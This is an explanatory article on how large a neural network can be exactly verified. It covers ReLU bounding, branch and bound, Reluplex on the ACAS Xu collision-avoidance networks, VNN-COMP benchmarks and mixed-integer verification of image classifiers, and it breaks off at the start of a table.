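# How large a neural network can be exactly verified, and how fast that limit has grown

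## What exact verification is and how network size is counted

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove what a trained neural network does on every input in some range. Testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs, so it can find errors but can't prove that there are none. This limit matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but that change the network's answer. A classifier can pass every test image and still fail on one that differs from a test image by a single step of brightness. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about it and tries to prove or disprove that the statement holds for every input in the range.

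Exact verification, which most researchers call complete verification, is the strictest form: given enough time, the program either proves a statement about the network or finds an input that violates it. This takes a lot of computation, and for most of the field's history it has only been possible for small networks. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that made the field well known in 2017 had 300 neurons each. How much the limit has grown since then depends a good deal on what one counts.

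### Networks and properties

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of *SoK*, a survey of robustness proofs (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a feed-forward ReLU network starts from the input z₁ = x and alternates two operations. An affine step computes ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, where the matrix Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and the vector bᵢ its biases. Then the ReLU acts on each number separately, giving zᵢ₊₁ = max(0, ẑᵢ₊₁). The last affine step has no ReLU after it and gives the output, which for a classifier is one score per class. The definition also covers convolutional layers, because they are affine steps. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to rewrite max pooling, a layer that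 keeps the largest of several values, as affine steps and ReLUs, so the definition covers that too.

A property consists of an input region and an output condition, and it holds if every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. The most common example is local robustness. Take an image x that the network assigns to the correct class t, let every input value move by at most ε, and require that the score of t stay above every other score:

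N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ⱼ for every class j ≠ t and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

The number ε is the perturbation radius. On images with values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit pixel value. Networks used as controllers are verified against other conditions. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives one for the collision-avoidance networks: when an intruder aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rank a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option.

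Bunel and colleagues reduce all such conditions to one form. They add a few layers to the end of the network so that it has a single output number, and the property holds exactly when that number is positive throughout the region. Verification then becomes a question about the sign of a minimum. (The competition literature uses a convention that trips up newcomers. It poses the question as a search for a counterexample, so "sat" means that the property is false and "unsat" that it is proven.)

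### Complete and incomplete verifiers

The method that takes the least computation is to bound the network's minimum output from above. A program starts at some input and follows the network's gradient downhill, looking for a point where the output is negative. Finding one proves the property false, but failing to find one doesn't prove it true, since a better search might have succeeded.

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the true minimum. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may just be loose (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Fast and Complete*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such verifier, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered that year. It runs a gradient search, then two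 bounding methods, the second requiring more computation than the first, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the matter, however much time remains.

Where an incomplete verifier would return "unknown", a complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller ones until it has answered each of them. The guarantee of an answer assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers only approximate, and has no time limit. In practice, a complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

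### Why the cases multiply and how bounds remove them

For a given region of network inputs, a verifier can compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input. Throughout the region, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged if l ≥ 0 and outputs zero if u ≤ 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it behaves as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, because it may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

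Fixing each unstable neuron as on or off makes every ReLU linear, so the whole network becomes one affine function of the input. Each choice also adds a linear inequality to the region, requiring the neuron's input to be at least zero if it is on or at most zero if it is off. Minimising an affine function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k such programs, and solving them all answers the question.

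The worst case, 2^k, becomes very large when many neurons are unstable. To illustrate how much computation bounds require, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. With 800 unstable neurons, 2^k has 241 digits. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that avoids exponential time on every network. As Zhou and colleagues note, making neurons stable shrinks the worst case by a multiplicative factor. Ten fewer unstable neurons divide it by 1,024.

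Tight limits are thus worth a lot, and there are cheap and less cheap ways to get them. Interval arithmetic goes through the network one layer at a time. To find the lowest value that can enter a neuron, it combines each positive weight with the lower limit of the incoming value and each negative weight with the upper limit. In symbols,

l̂ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and û = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. This costs about as much as running the network a few times, but it treats the incoming values as if they could all take their worst settings together, which they often cannot, because they depend on the same input. Linear relaxation keeps track of part of that dependence. It replaces each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one above it and one below:

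αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier can pass such lines back through the layers until it bounds the output by a linear function of the input.

Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which combines bounding with case analysis. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the output over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks one unstable neuron, splits the problem into an "on" half and an "off" half, and bounds the output in each. If a half has a positive bound and m undecided unstable neurons, that bound settles up to 2^m cases at once. The verifier then splits the remaining halves again.

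How well this works varies enormously, even on one network. Xu and colleagues ran several verifiers on small image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. On the easy properties of the smallest network, an older branch-and-bound program decided every property after an average of 585 branches, fewer than the 1,024 cases needed to list every combination for just ten unstable neurons. On the hard properties of the same network, their own faster verifier explored about 97,000 branches on average and still left 13% of the properties undecided. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) compares verification to propositional satisfiability, a logic problem that has the same exponential worst case but whose solvers can still handle very large instances. This gives some reason for hope, though only experiments can show how similar the two problems are in practice.

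### A network with two ReLUs

All of this fits into a network small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.1).

The example network has one input, two ReLUs and seven parameters (two input weights, two hidden biases, two output weights and an output bias of zero). At x = 0 the output y is 0.5. The property to verify is that y stays above 0 for every x within a given radius of 0.

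At radius 0.05, the input to the first ReLU lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so that neuron is always on. The input to the second lies between −0.15 and −0.05, so that neuron is always off. Both neurons are stable, which leaves only one case, y = x + 0.5. Its minimum is 0.45, so the property holds.

At radius 0.2 the first neuron is still always on, but the second neuron's input now ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so it is unstable. Where it is off (x up to 0.1), y = x + 0.5, which is at least 0.3. Where it is on (x from 0.1 to 0.2), y = 0.7 − x, which is at least 0.5. The property holds in both cases, but a verifier could prove it without splitting, because interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1.

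At a radius of 0.3, that shortcut fails. The interval bound drops to 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2, so a program with no better method would have to answer "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.2. Linear relaxation recovers this minimum by bounding the second ReLU from above with the line (x + 0.3)/3. This gives y ≥ x + 0.5 − 2(x + 0.3)/3 = x/3 + 0.3, which is never less than 0.2 in the region. The property and the number of unstable neurons are the same as at radius 0.2, and the better bound makes the split unnecessary.

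At radius 1 both neurons are unstable, so there are four on/off patterns to check. With both off (x up to −0.5), y = 0. With the first on and the second off (x from −0.5 to 0.1), y = x + 0.5. With both on (x from 0.1 upwards), y = 0.7 − x, which falls to −0.3 at x = 1. The fourth pattern, first off and second on, cannot occur because x would have to be below −0.5 and above 0.1 at once. The property is false, and x = −0.6 is a counterexample because the output there is 0, which is not above 0.

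The impossible pattern can make a verifier incomplete. For example, y > −1 is true at radius 1, but a verifier can fail to prove it if it uses only fast bounding methods of the kind that Xu and colleagues study. In the fourth pattern, which no input produces, these methods set the first neuron to zero and the second to its linear form, then drop the inequalities that came with those choices. They therefore compute y = 0.2 − 2x over the whole region, with a minimum of −1.8. This bound is too low to prove the property, and no neuron remains to split, so the verifier cannot finish. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such methods alone is incomplete, and that it becomes complete if a linear-programming solver checks the final cases for contradictions.

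Increasing the radius from 0.05 to 1 took the problem from one case to three, although the network's seven parameters stayed the same. A larger radius does not always make the problem harder, though. At radius 1 the property fails on 40% of the region, so a few random guesses would refute it. At radius 0.51 it fails on about 1%, and at 0.49 it holds by a margin of 0.01. Both are easy to settle with one input, but in a network with thousands of inputs the hard instances tend to be near the radius at which the property starts to fail, where counterexamples are rare and proofs need tight bounds. Bunel and colleagues used this observation to build test sets, varying ε on one small network to get easy and hard properties without changing the architecture.

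### Measures of size

The number of parameters in a network, meaning the weights and biases learned in training, is a weak guide to how hard the network is to verify, though it is the figure most people quote. A convolutional filter with 3 × 3 weights and one bias has ten parameters, but it produces 1,024 ReLUs when applied at every position of a 32 × 32 image. A fully connected layer from 3,072 inputs to ten neurons has 30,730 parameters and ten ReLUs.

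The number of ReLUs is a better measure of difficulty, because it caps the number of unstable neurons. Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, but that number depends on the input region as well as the network. It also depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are, so two tools can report different counts for the same problem. Training matters too. Certified training usually lowers accuracy somewhat but makes robustness easier to prove, so two networks of identical shape can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

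Another measure is the effective input dimension, the number of input values that the property allows to vary. In the two-neuron example, a single input moves along a line, which is why only three of the four patterns could occur. When few inputs vary, the verifier can also prove the property by splitting the input region instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image gives 2^3072, so most verifiers split neurons for images.

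The entries for VNN-COMP 2026 that Ladner and colleagues list show how loosely these measures go together:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two-level lattice networks, a special ReLU design | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
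| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

The largest lattice network has nearly twenty times as many parameters as the TinyImageNet classifier, but its properties vary only two input numbers. The VGG-16 row covers one network with very different properties, and a proof about a single pixel is a much smaller achievement than one about the whole image. The sizes are for all the problems people submitted, whether or not a tool solved them.

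VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020 and supplies much of the comparable evidence. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and its proposer chooses the time limits. The rules cap their total at six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks have budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives the same definition and the same cap, so the format has been steady for some years. According to Brix and colleagues, the teams of 2020 used their own machines, with between 4 and 40 processors, and the organisers began running all the tools on rented hardware of equal cost in 2021. Networks and properties now come in standard file formats, ONNX and VNN-LIB.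 A correct proof or counterexample earns a tool 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and in 2026 a wrong answer lost it 150. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances with a combined budget of 147.5 hours, an average of just under two and a half minutes each.

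An instance counts as decided if the verifier returns a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. The share of instances decided depends on how the benchmark was filtered, and proposers often remove the easy instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark of 2026 leaves out images that a basic bounding method can settle, and the vision-transformer benchmark also leaves out those for which a gradient search finds a counterexample. Both allow 100 seconds per instance. A tool that decides half of such a set might decide most of the unfiltered test images, or might fail on many more of them if the radius were doubled. A parameter count alone gives only the size of the network someone tried to verify, so a record of exact verification must include the network, the property, the share of instances decided and the time limit.

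## 2010 to 2017: from toy networks to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Bunel and colleagues credit the first method for verifying a neural network to Radoslaw Zakrzewski, in 2001. His networks had a single hidden layer of smooth neurons, and he wanted them to replace look-up tables in flight software, such as one that gives the amount of fuel in an aircraft's tank. In his patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argues that a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so certifying one should be no harder than certifying a look-up table. His procedure lays a grid over the input range and runs the network at every grid point. It then bounds the output between grid points using a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the bounds are too loose, a finer grid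 tightens them.

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works for the three or so inputs of a fuel table but not for an image. Bunel and colleagues class it as complete on the assumption that the network is twice differentiable, which rules out ReLUs. Even then, no finite grid can establish whether the output stays within its permitted limit if it only just reaches that limit.

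In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, which the 2018 survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* treats as the start of the field. Their network predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's position from its six joint angles, and they wanted to prove that the prediction never left a given range. They replaced the smooth activation function with a staircase of boxes that contains it, and a solver then searched this coarser model for a violation. When the solver found one, their program ran the real network on the same input. If the real prediction stayed in range, the program made the boxes smaller and tried again.

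For a permitted range of ±0.6 metres, the program found a proof in one round and 0.8 seconds. At ±0.575 metres it needed 11 rounds to find a proof, and at ±0.55 metres it needed 12 to find a real violation. The cases close to the network's true limit were the hard ones, as with the perturbation radius in image problems. The algorithm is not complete in the strict sense, although Pulina and Tacchella call it complete. If the permitted range ended exactly at the network's largest output, the boxes would always extend slightly past it and the refinement would never stop.

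Accounts of these networks' sizes differ somewhat. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gives six nodes for the 2010 work, while *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives 10 to 20 hidden nodes for Pulina and Tacchella's papers of 2010 and 2012. Ehlers also cites a 2015 attempt to verify a controller for an inverted pendulum, where 26 nodes were already a challenge for a state-of-the-art solver.

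### Why general solvers stalled

The switch to ReLU networks made exact answers easier to get in principle, because fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves only linear programs. General-purpose solvers for such problems already existed. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a routine that checks the arithmetic each set of choices implies. A ReLU can be encoded for them as "if z ≥ 0 then z, else 0", but the search then treats every ReLU as a free choice and may go through up to 2^n combinations for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues observed that this worst case also occurs in practice.

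Optimisation software such as the commercial solver Gurobi uses a different encoding. Each ReLU gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and a very large constant M cancels the inequalities that do not apply to the chosen case. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values. When M is huge and a variable equals one half, the inequalities allow the ReLU almost any output, so the solver's initial bound contains almost no information about the network. Katz and colleagues used this encoding in their comparison. Gurobi's logs showed that it finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise ran out of time.

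Ehlers's program Planet, published a few months after Reluplex, added the missing information. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output y, Planet adds y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line from linear relaxation, which together confine the point (z, y) to a triangle. It first computes limits on z with interval arithmetic. It then minimises and maximises each node's value under all the inequalities, including the one that describes a violation of the property. This gives tighter limits and therefore smaller triangles.

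Planet searches like a logic solver. It fixes some ReLUs as on or off and uses a linear program to check whether the triangles still allow a violation. If they don't, it finds a small subset of the choices that already causes the contradiction and records it, so that it never tries the same combination again. It also propagates bounds after every choice, since turning one neuron off may force another on. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the linear program is exact, which makes Planet complete apart from rounding error.

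Ehlers tested Planet on 500 robustness questions about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices, an SMT solver, and Gurobi were both too slow to be practical on the plain encodings. When Ehlers added the triangle inequalities to Gurobi's encoding, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most of the questions. Much of the gain therefore came from the inequalities, which any decent search could use.

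His other test network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images. It had only 18 ReLUs, plus 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each. Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that no change of up to 8% per pixel, with the border fixed, would turn one particular 3 into a 4. At 12% it reached the four-hour limit without an answer. Ehlers also used Planet to search for an image that the network would label a 2 by a wide margin. It found one with a margin of 20 in about four minutes and one with a margin of 30 in about half an hour. It timed out at 35, but proved in under five minutes that no image reaches 50.

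### The ACAS Xu task

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs: the distance to an intruder, the intruder's bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. From these it picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (keep going), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The original design stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored neural networks as a compressed replacement.

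In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, the developers had limited the last two quantities to nine and five values respectively and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and five output scores, the lowest of which marks the recommended advisory. This gives each network 300 ReLUs and 13,305 weights and biases. All 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

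Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a dangerous recommendation on an untested input.

### Repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex allows some variables to be temporarily outside their bounds and moves them back one by one, while keeping a set of linear equations true throughout. Katz and colleagues treat ReLUs similarly. They represent each ReLU by two variables, its input b and its output f, and let the pair temporarily violate f = max(0, b).

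Their own example has two ReLUs and computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. If b₁ and b₂ are the inputs to the ReLUs and f₁ and f₂ are their outputs, the equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The value of y is below its lower bound. Reluplex raises y to 0.5 and also raises f₁ to 0.5, so that y = f₁ + f₂ stays true.
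2. All bounds now hold, but f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is still 0, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising b₁ to 0.5.
3. To restore b₁ = x, it raises x to 0.5, and b₂ = −x then becomes −0.5.
4. The second ReLU already satisfies its rule, because max(0, −0.5) is 0 and f₂ is 0. Everything holds, so x = 0.5 is an answer.

An SMT solver might have begun by choosing a state for each ReLU. Reluplex found the input without choosing any.

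On a real network, repairing one ReLU often pushes another variable out of bounds, and fixing that variable may break the same ReLU again. Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair. At the fifth, it stops repairing and splits the problem into one case with b ≥ 0, where f equals b, and another with b ≤ 0, where f is 0. Katz and colleagues chose the number five by experiment. The method is complete because the count is finite, so Reluplex must eventually either finish or split every ReLU, which leaves only ordinary linear programming.

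Reluplex also reduces the number of cases in two other ways. First, it derives tighter bounds from the equations, and if these show that some b must be positive, it can fix that ReLU as on without splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, all the rest were fixed. Second, it identifies which split led to a contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

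Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps it measures the accumulated rounding error, and it rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are correct.

### What Reluplex decided

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three, in one second each. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. All eight questions had a satisfying input, so the comparison measures how well the tools find such inputs, but not how well they prove that none exists. Gurobi also ran without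 the triangle inequalities that later helped it so much in Ehlers's experiments.

The main results concern ten properties of the kind a certification authority might ask for. The table gives the total time on the instances Reluplex decided.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proven, 4 timeouts | 110 |
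| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never ranks worst | 36 | 1 proven, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" never ranks best | 42 | all proven | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: "clear of conflict" never ranks best | 42 | all proven | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: advise strong right | 1 | proven | 5.4 |
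| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": advise strong left | 1 | proven | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, on another network: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 5.5 |

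Reluplex decided 166 of 171 instances, each pairing one network with one property, in about ten days of computing. It proved the property in 130 instances and found a counterexample in 36. A proof took about five minutes per network for property 4 and about two hours and forty minutes for property 1.

The 35 networks that violate property 2 are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The counterexample to property 8 was more useful because it gave a specific input for which the network's advice differed from the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

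Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs. For one of these, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1, so a radius ten times larger made the proof about 2,400 times slower. Proving a stronger property, which limits how much the scores can differ between any two nearby inputs in the range, requires two copies of the network side by side. They managed this only for small networks.

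They describe the ACAS Xu networks as an order of magnitude larger than any that earlier methods could verify, which is consistent with the 20 to 26 nodes reported before. Ladner and colleagues still list the networks among the benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2026, although tools had become much faster on them by then.

### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check a supposed counterexample by running the network. It is harder to show that a fast verifier could solve every other problem in NP.

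The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be that hard. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + (1 − B) + C)).

The result is 0 when A and C are false and B is true, and 1 in every other case. A final neuron adds up the results for all n clauses. The sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a verifier that decides whether the network can output n has solved the logic problem.

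One gap remains in the proof, because network inputs are real numbers and could take values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues try to exclude these values by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε. This doesn't work as printed, because both terms are zero at x = 0.5, which satisfies the condition. A simple change fixes the proof, so the theorem still holds. For x between 0 and 1, x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero forces each input to be true or false.

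The network in this construction grows only in proportion to the formula, so a verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do. The theorem describes how the worst case grows over all possible networks. It does not imply that a particular network with 300 ReLUs requires close to 2^300 steps, and training does not usually produce networks that encode logic puzzles. On ACAS Xu, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 across the decided properties, far below 300. Trained networks can still be hard to verify, however. Reluplex could not decide property 7, which concerned one network of the same size as all the others.

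### Five wide inputs and thousands of narrow ones

Property 7 covers nearly every input the network could receive, with any bearing, any heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet and almost any speed. Property 3, which Reluplex proved in about 11 minutes per network, restricts the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the bearing to within a few degrees of straight ahead. Property 7's wider ranges make many more ReLUs unstable.

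The ACAS Xu networks are easier to verify because they have only five inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, and 50 such boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The first layer therefore has at most that many on/off patterns, rather than 2^50, or about 10^15. Within each piece, the next layer is again linear in the five inputs, so the same limit applies to each layer in turn. This gives the whole network at most about 10^38 possible patterns instead of 10^90. That is still far too many to list, but with so few inputs a verifier can also split the input range itself.

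Image robustness problems, by contrast, have many inputs, but each pixel moves only slightly, so many neurons are stable from the start. With 784 inputs, however, geometry no longer limits the on/off patterns of 50 first-layer ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues point out that rules for splitting the input range do well on small problems but require too much computation with many inputs, or become ineffective on convolutional networks. In 2017, Planet could reach its four-hour limit on a digit classifier with 18 ReLUs, while Reluplex was proving properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300. The tools and time limits differed, but a growth curve that starts with ACAS Xu and continues with image classifiers still combines two different kinds of problem.

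## 2017 to 2019: integer programming and the first networks with 100,000 ReLUs

In Katz and colleagues' comparison, the commercial solver Gurobi answered only three of eight questions about ACAS Xu networks. About two years later, researchers used the same solver to set a much larger record, because they had learned to prepare the problems better. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expressed verification as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Several groups had already tried this with looser constants in the constraints, but Tjeng and colleagues computed tight constants for each neuron and each image before the solver began its search.

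### One ReLU and one 0/1 variable

Take an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on z, so that l < 0 < u. A variable a is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. The encoding is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l and has no effect, since z is never below l. If a is 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, which with y ≥ z gives y = z, and the third only limits y to at most u. The five conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

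Gurobi solves such a problem by branch and bound. It first allows fractional values of a, then splits on one a at a time into the cases a = 0 and a = 1. The number of branches it needs depends on l and u. When a can be fractional, the third inequality requires it to be at least y/u, and the fourth requires it to be at most (z − l − y)/(−l). Some value of a satisfies both only if y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the same triangle that Ehlers had added to Gurobi's constraints. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.3, the input to the second ReLU lies between −0.4 and 0.2. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.13. If the bounds were −1,000 and 1,000, it would allow outputs up to 500.

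Tight bounds also remove variables, because a neuron that they show to be stable needs no 0/1 variable.

### Most of the work comes before the search

Tjeng and colleagues compute bounds with several methods, which they apply from fastest to slowest. The program starts with interval arithmetic, and if that shows that a neuron is stable, it moves on to the next neuron. Otherwise it solves linear programs that maximise and minimise the neuron's input, with all earlier ReLUs replaced by their triangle relaxations. A third method keeps the 0/1 variables of the earlier layers. It gives the best possible bounds but can take exponential time, though the solver can stop early and use the best bound it has found so far.

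The program treats the output scores in the same way. It drops any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score, because the dropped class can't win anywhere in the region.

These bounds apply only to the inputs the property allows. Each pixel has to stay within ε of its original value and within the valid range from 0 to 1. A black background pixel, with value 0, can therefore only become brighter. This halves its range, and narrower ranges leave more neurons stable.

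Tjeng and colleagues measured each step's contribution by removing the steps one at a time and verifying an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at radius 0.1. The table gives the average seconds per image.

| Step removed | Computing bounds | Search | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cheap methods before linear programs | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Restriction to nearby inputs when computing bounds | 1.49, plus 3,593 once | 56.47 | 0.47% |
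| Separate lower and upper bounds (first 100 images only) | 4,465 | 133 | 3% |

In the last row, the encoding uses −M and M as the bounds, where M is the larger of −l and u. No neuron can be identified as stable from these bounds, so all 4,804 need a 0/1 variable. With every step in place, the search takes 0.08 seconds, and Gurobi finishes without branching on more than 95% of the images.

Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with Reluplex on small digit classifiers with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The task was to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose a given wrong class. Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster when they measured the change by its largest effect on any pixel. These networks are even smaller than the ACAS Xu ones and have many more inputs, so the speedup may not carry over to the problems Katz and colleagues built Reluplex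 for. In the same test, the best radius that incomplete verifiers could guarantee was less than half the true one on networks not trained for easy verification.

### An exact error rate on MNIST

The 4,804-ReLU classifier is a convolutional network trained to be robust at radius 0.1. Without any perturbation, it misclassifies 1.89% of the 10,000 test images. Before the MILP result, researchers knew only that its error under attack was between 4.11%, the share of images on which a strong gradient attack succeeded, and 5.82%, the share on which an incomplete verifier could not rule out errors. This left 171 images undecided.

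Tjeng and colleagues decided all of them. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images, counting those the network already gets wrong, and proved the network robust on the other 95.62%. In 27 of the 171 open cases, the attack had missed an adversarial example. In the other 144, the network was robust but the incomplete verifier had failed to prove it. They reported that this was the first exact measurement of an MNIST classifier's accuracy under such attacks at this radius. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, or about ten hours for the whole test set, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

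The gradient attack missed more adversarial examples as the radius grew. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network of the same design trained to be robust at radius 0.4. Its exact error under attack was 48.98%, but the gradient attack found an error of only 39.22%. For most of the images on which the attack failed, the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the permitted region.

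These results also depend on the solver. With the open-source solver Cbc in place of Gurobi, the average time on the radius-0.1 network rose to 18.92 seconds and some images timed out. With GLPK, another free solver, it rose to 35.78 seconds and almost 4% of images timed out.

### The network with 107,496 ReLUs

The largest network Tjeng and colleagues verified sorts the 32 × 32 colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. It is a residual network, in which some connections skip layers and add a layer's input to the output of a later one. It has 107,496 ReLUs, about 358 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The property allows all 3,072 input values to change by up to 8/255.

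Eric Wong and colleagues had trained this network in 2018 for their work on provable defences. Their method uses linear relaxation to compute an upper limit on the loss that any permitted change to the input can cause, and trains the network to lower that limit. On average, the verifier proved 105,590 of the ReLUs stable per image, leaving 1,906, or 1.8% of the total, that might be unstable. It decided 99.69% of the samples, in 15.23 seconds on average, and reached the time limit on the rest.

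The share of decided samples overstates the verifier's performance, because the network misclassifies 72.93% of the test images before any pixel is changed. Each of those images is already a counterexample, so it requires no proof. Only the 27% that the network classifies correctly test the verifier, and it left about 1.1% of those undecided. That is still an impressive result for a verifier, but the classifier would be of little practical use.

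The record dates from 2018 or early 2019, although *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* first appeared in November 2017. A version that cites work from April 2018 still covers only MNIST classifiers with at most 4,804 ReLUs. The residual network is in the February 2019 version, for that year's ICLR conference, and may already have been in the drafts reviewed in autumn 2018.

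The other networks in the paper show how little the total number of ReLUs says about difficulty.

| Network and training | Radius | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Mean seconds |
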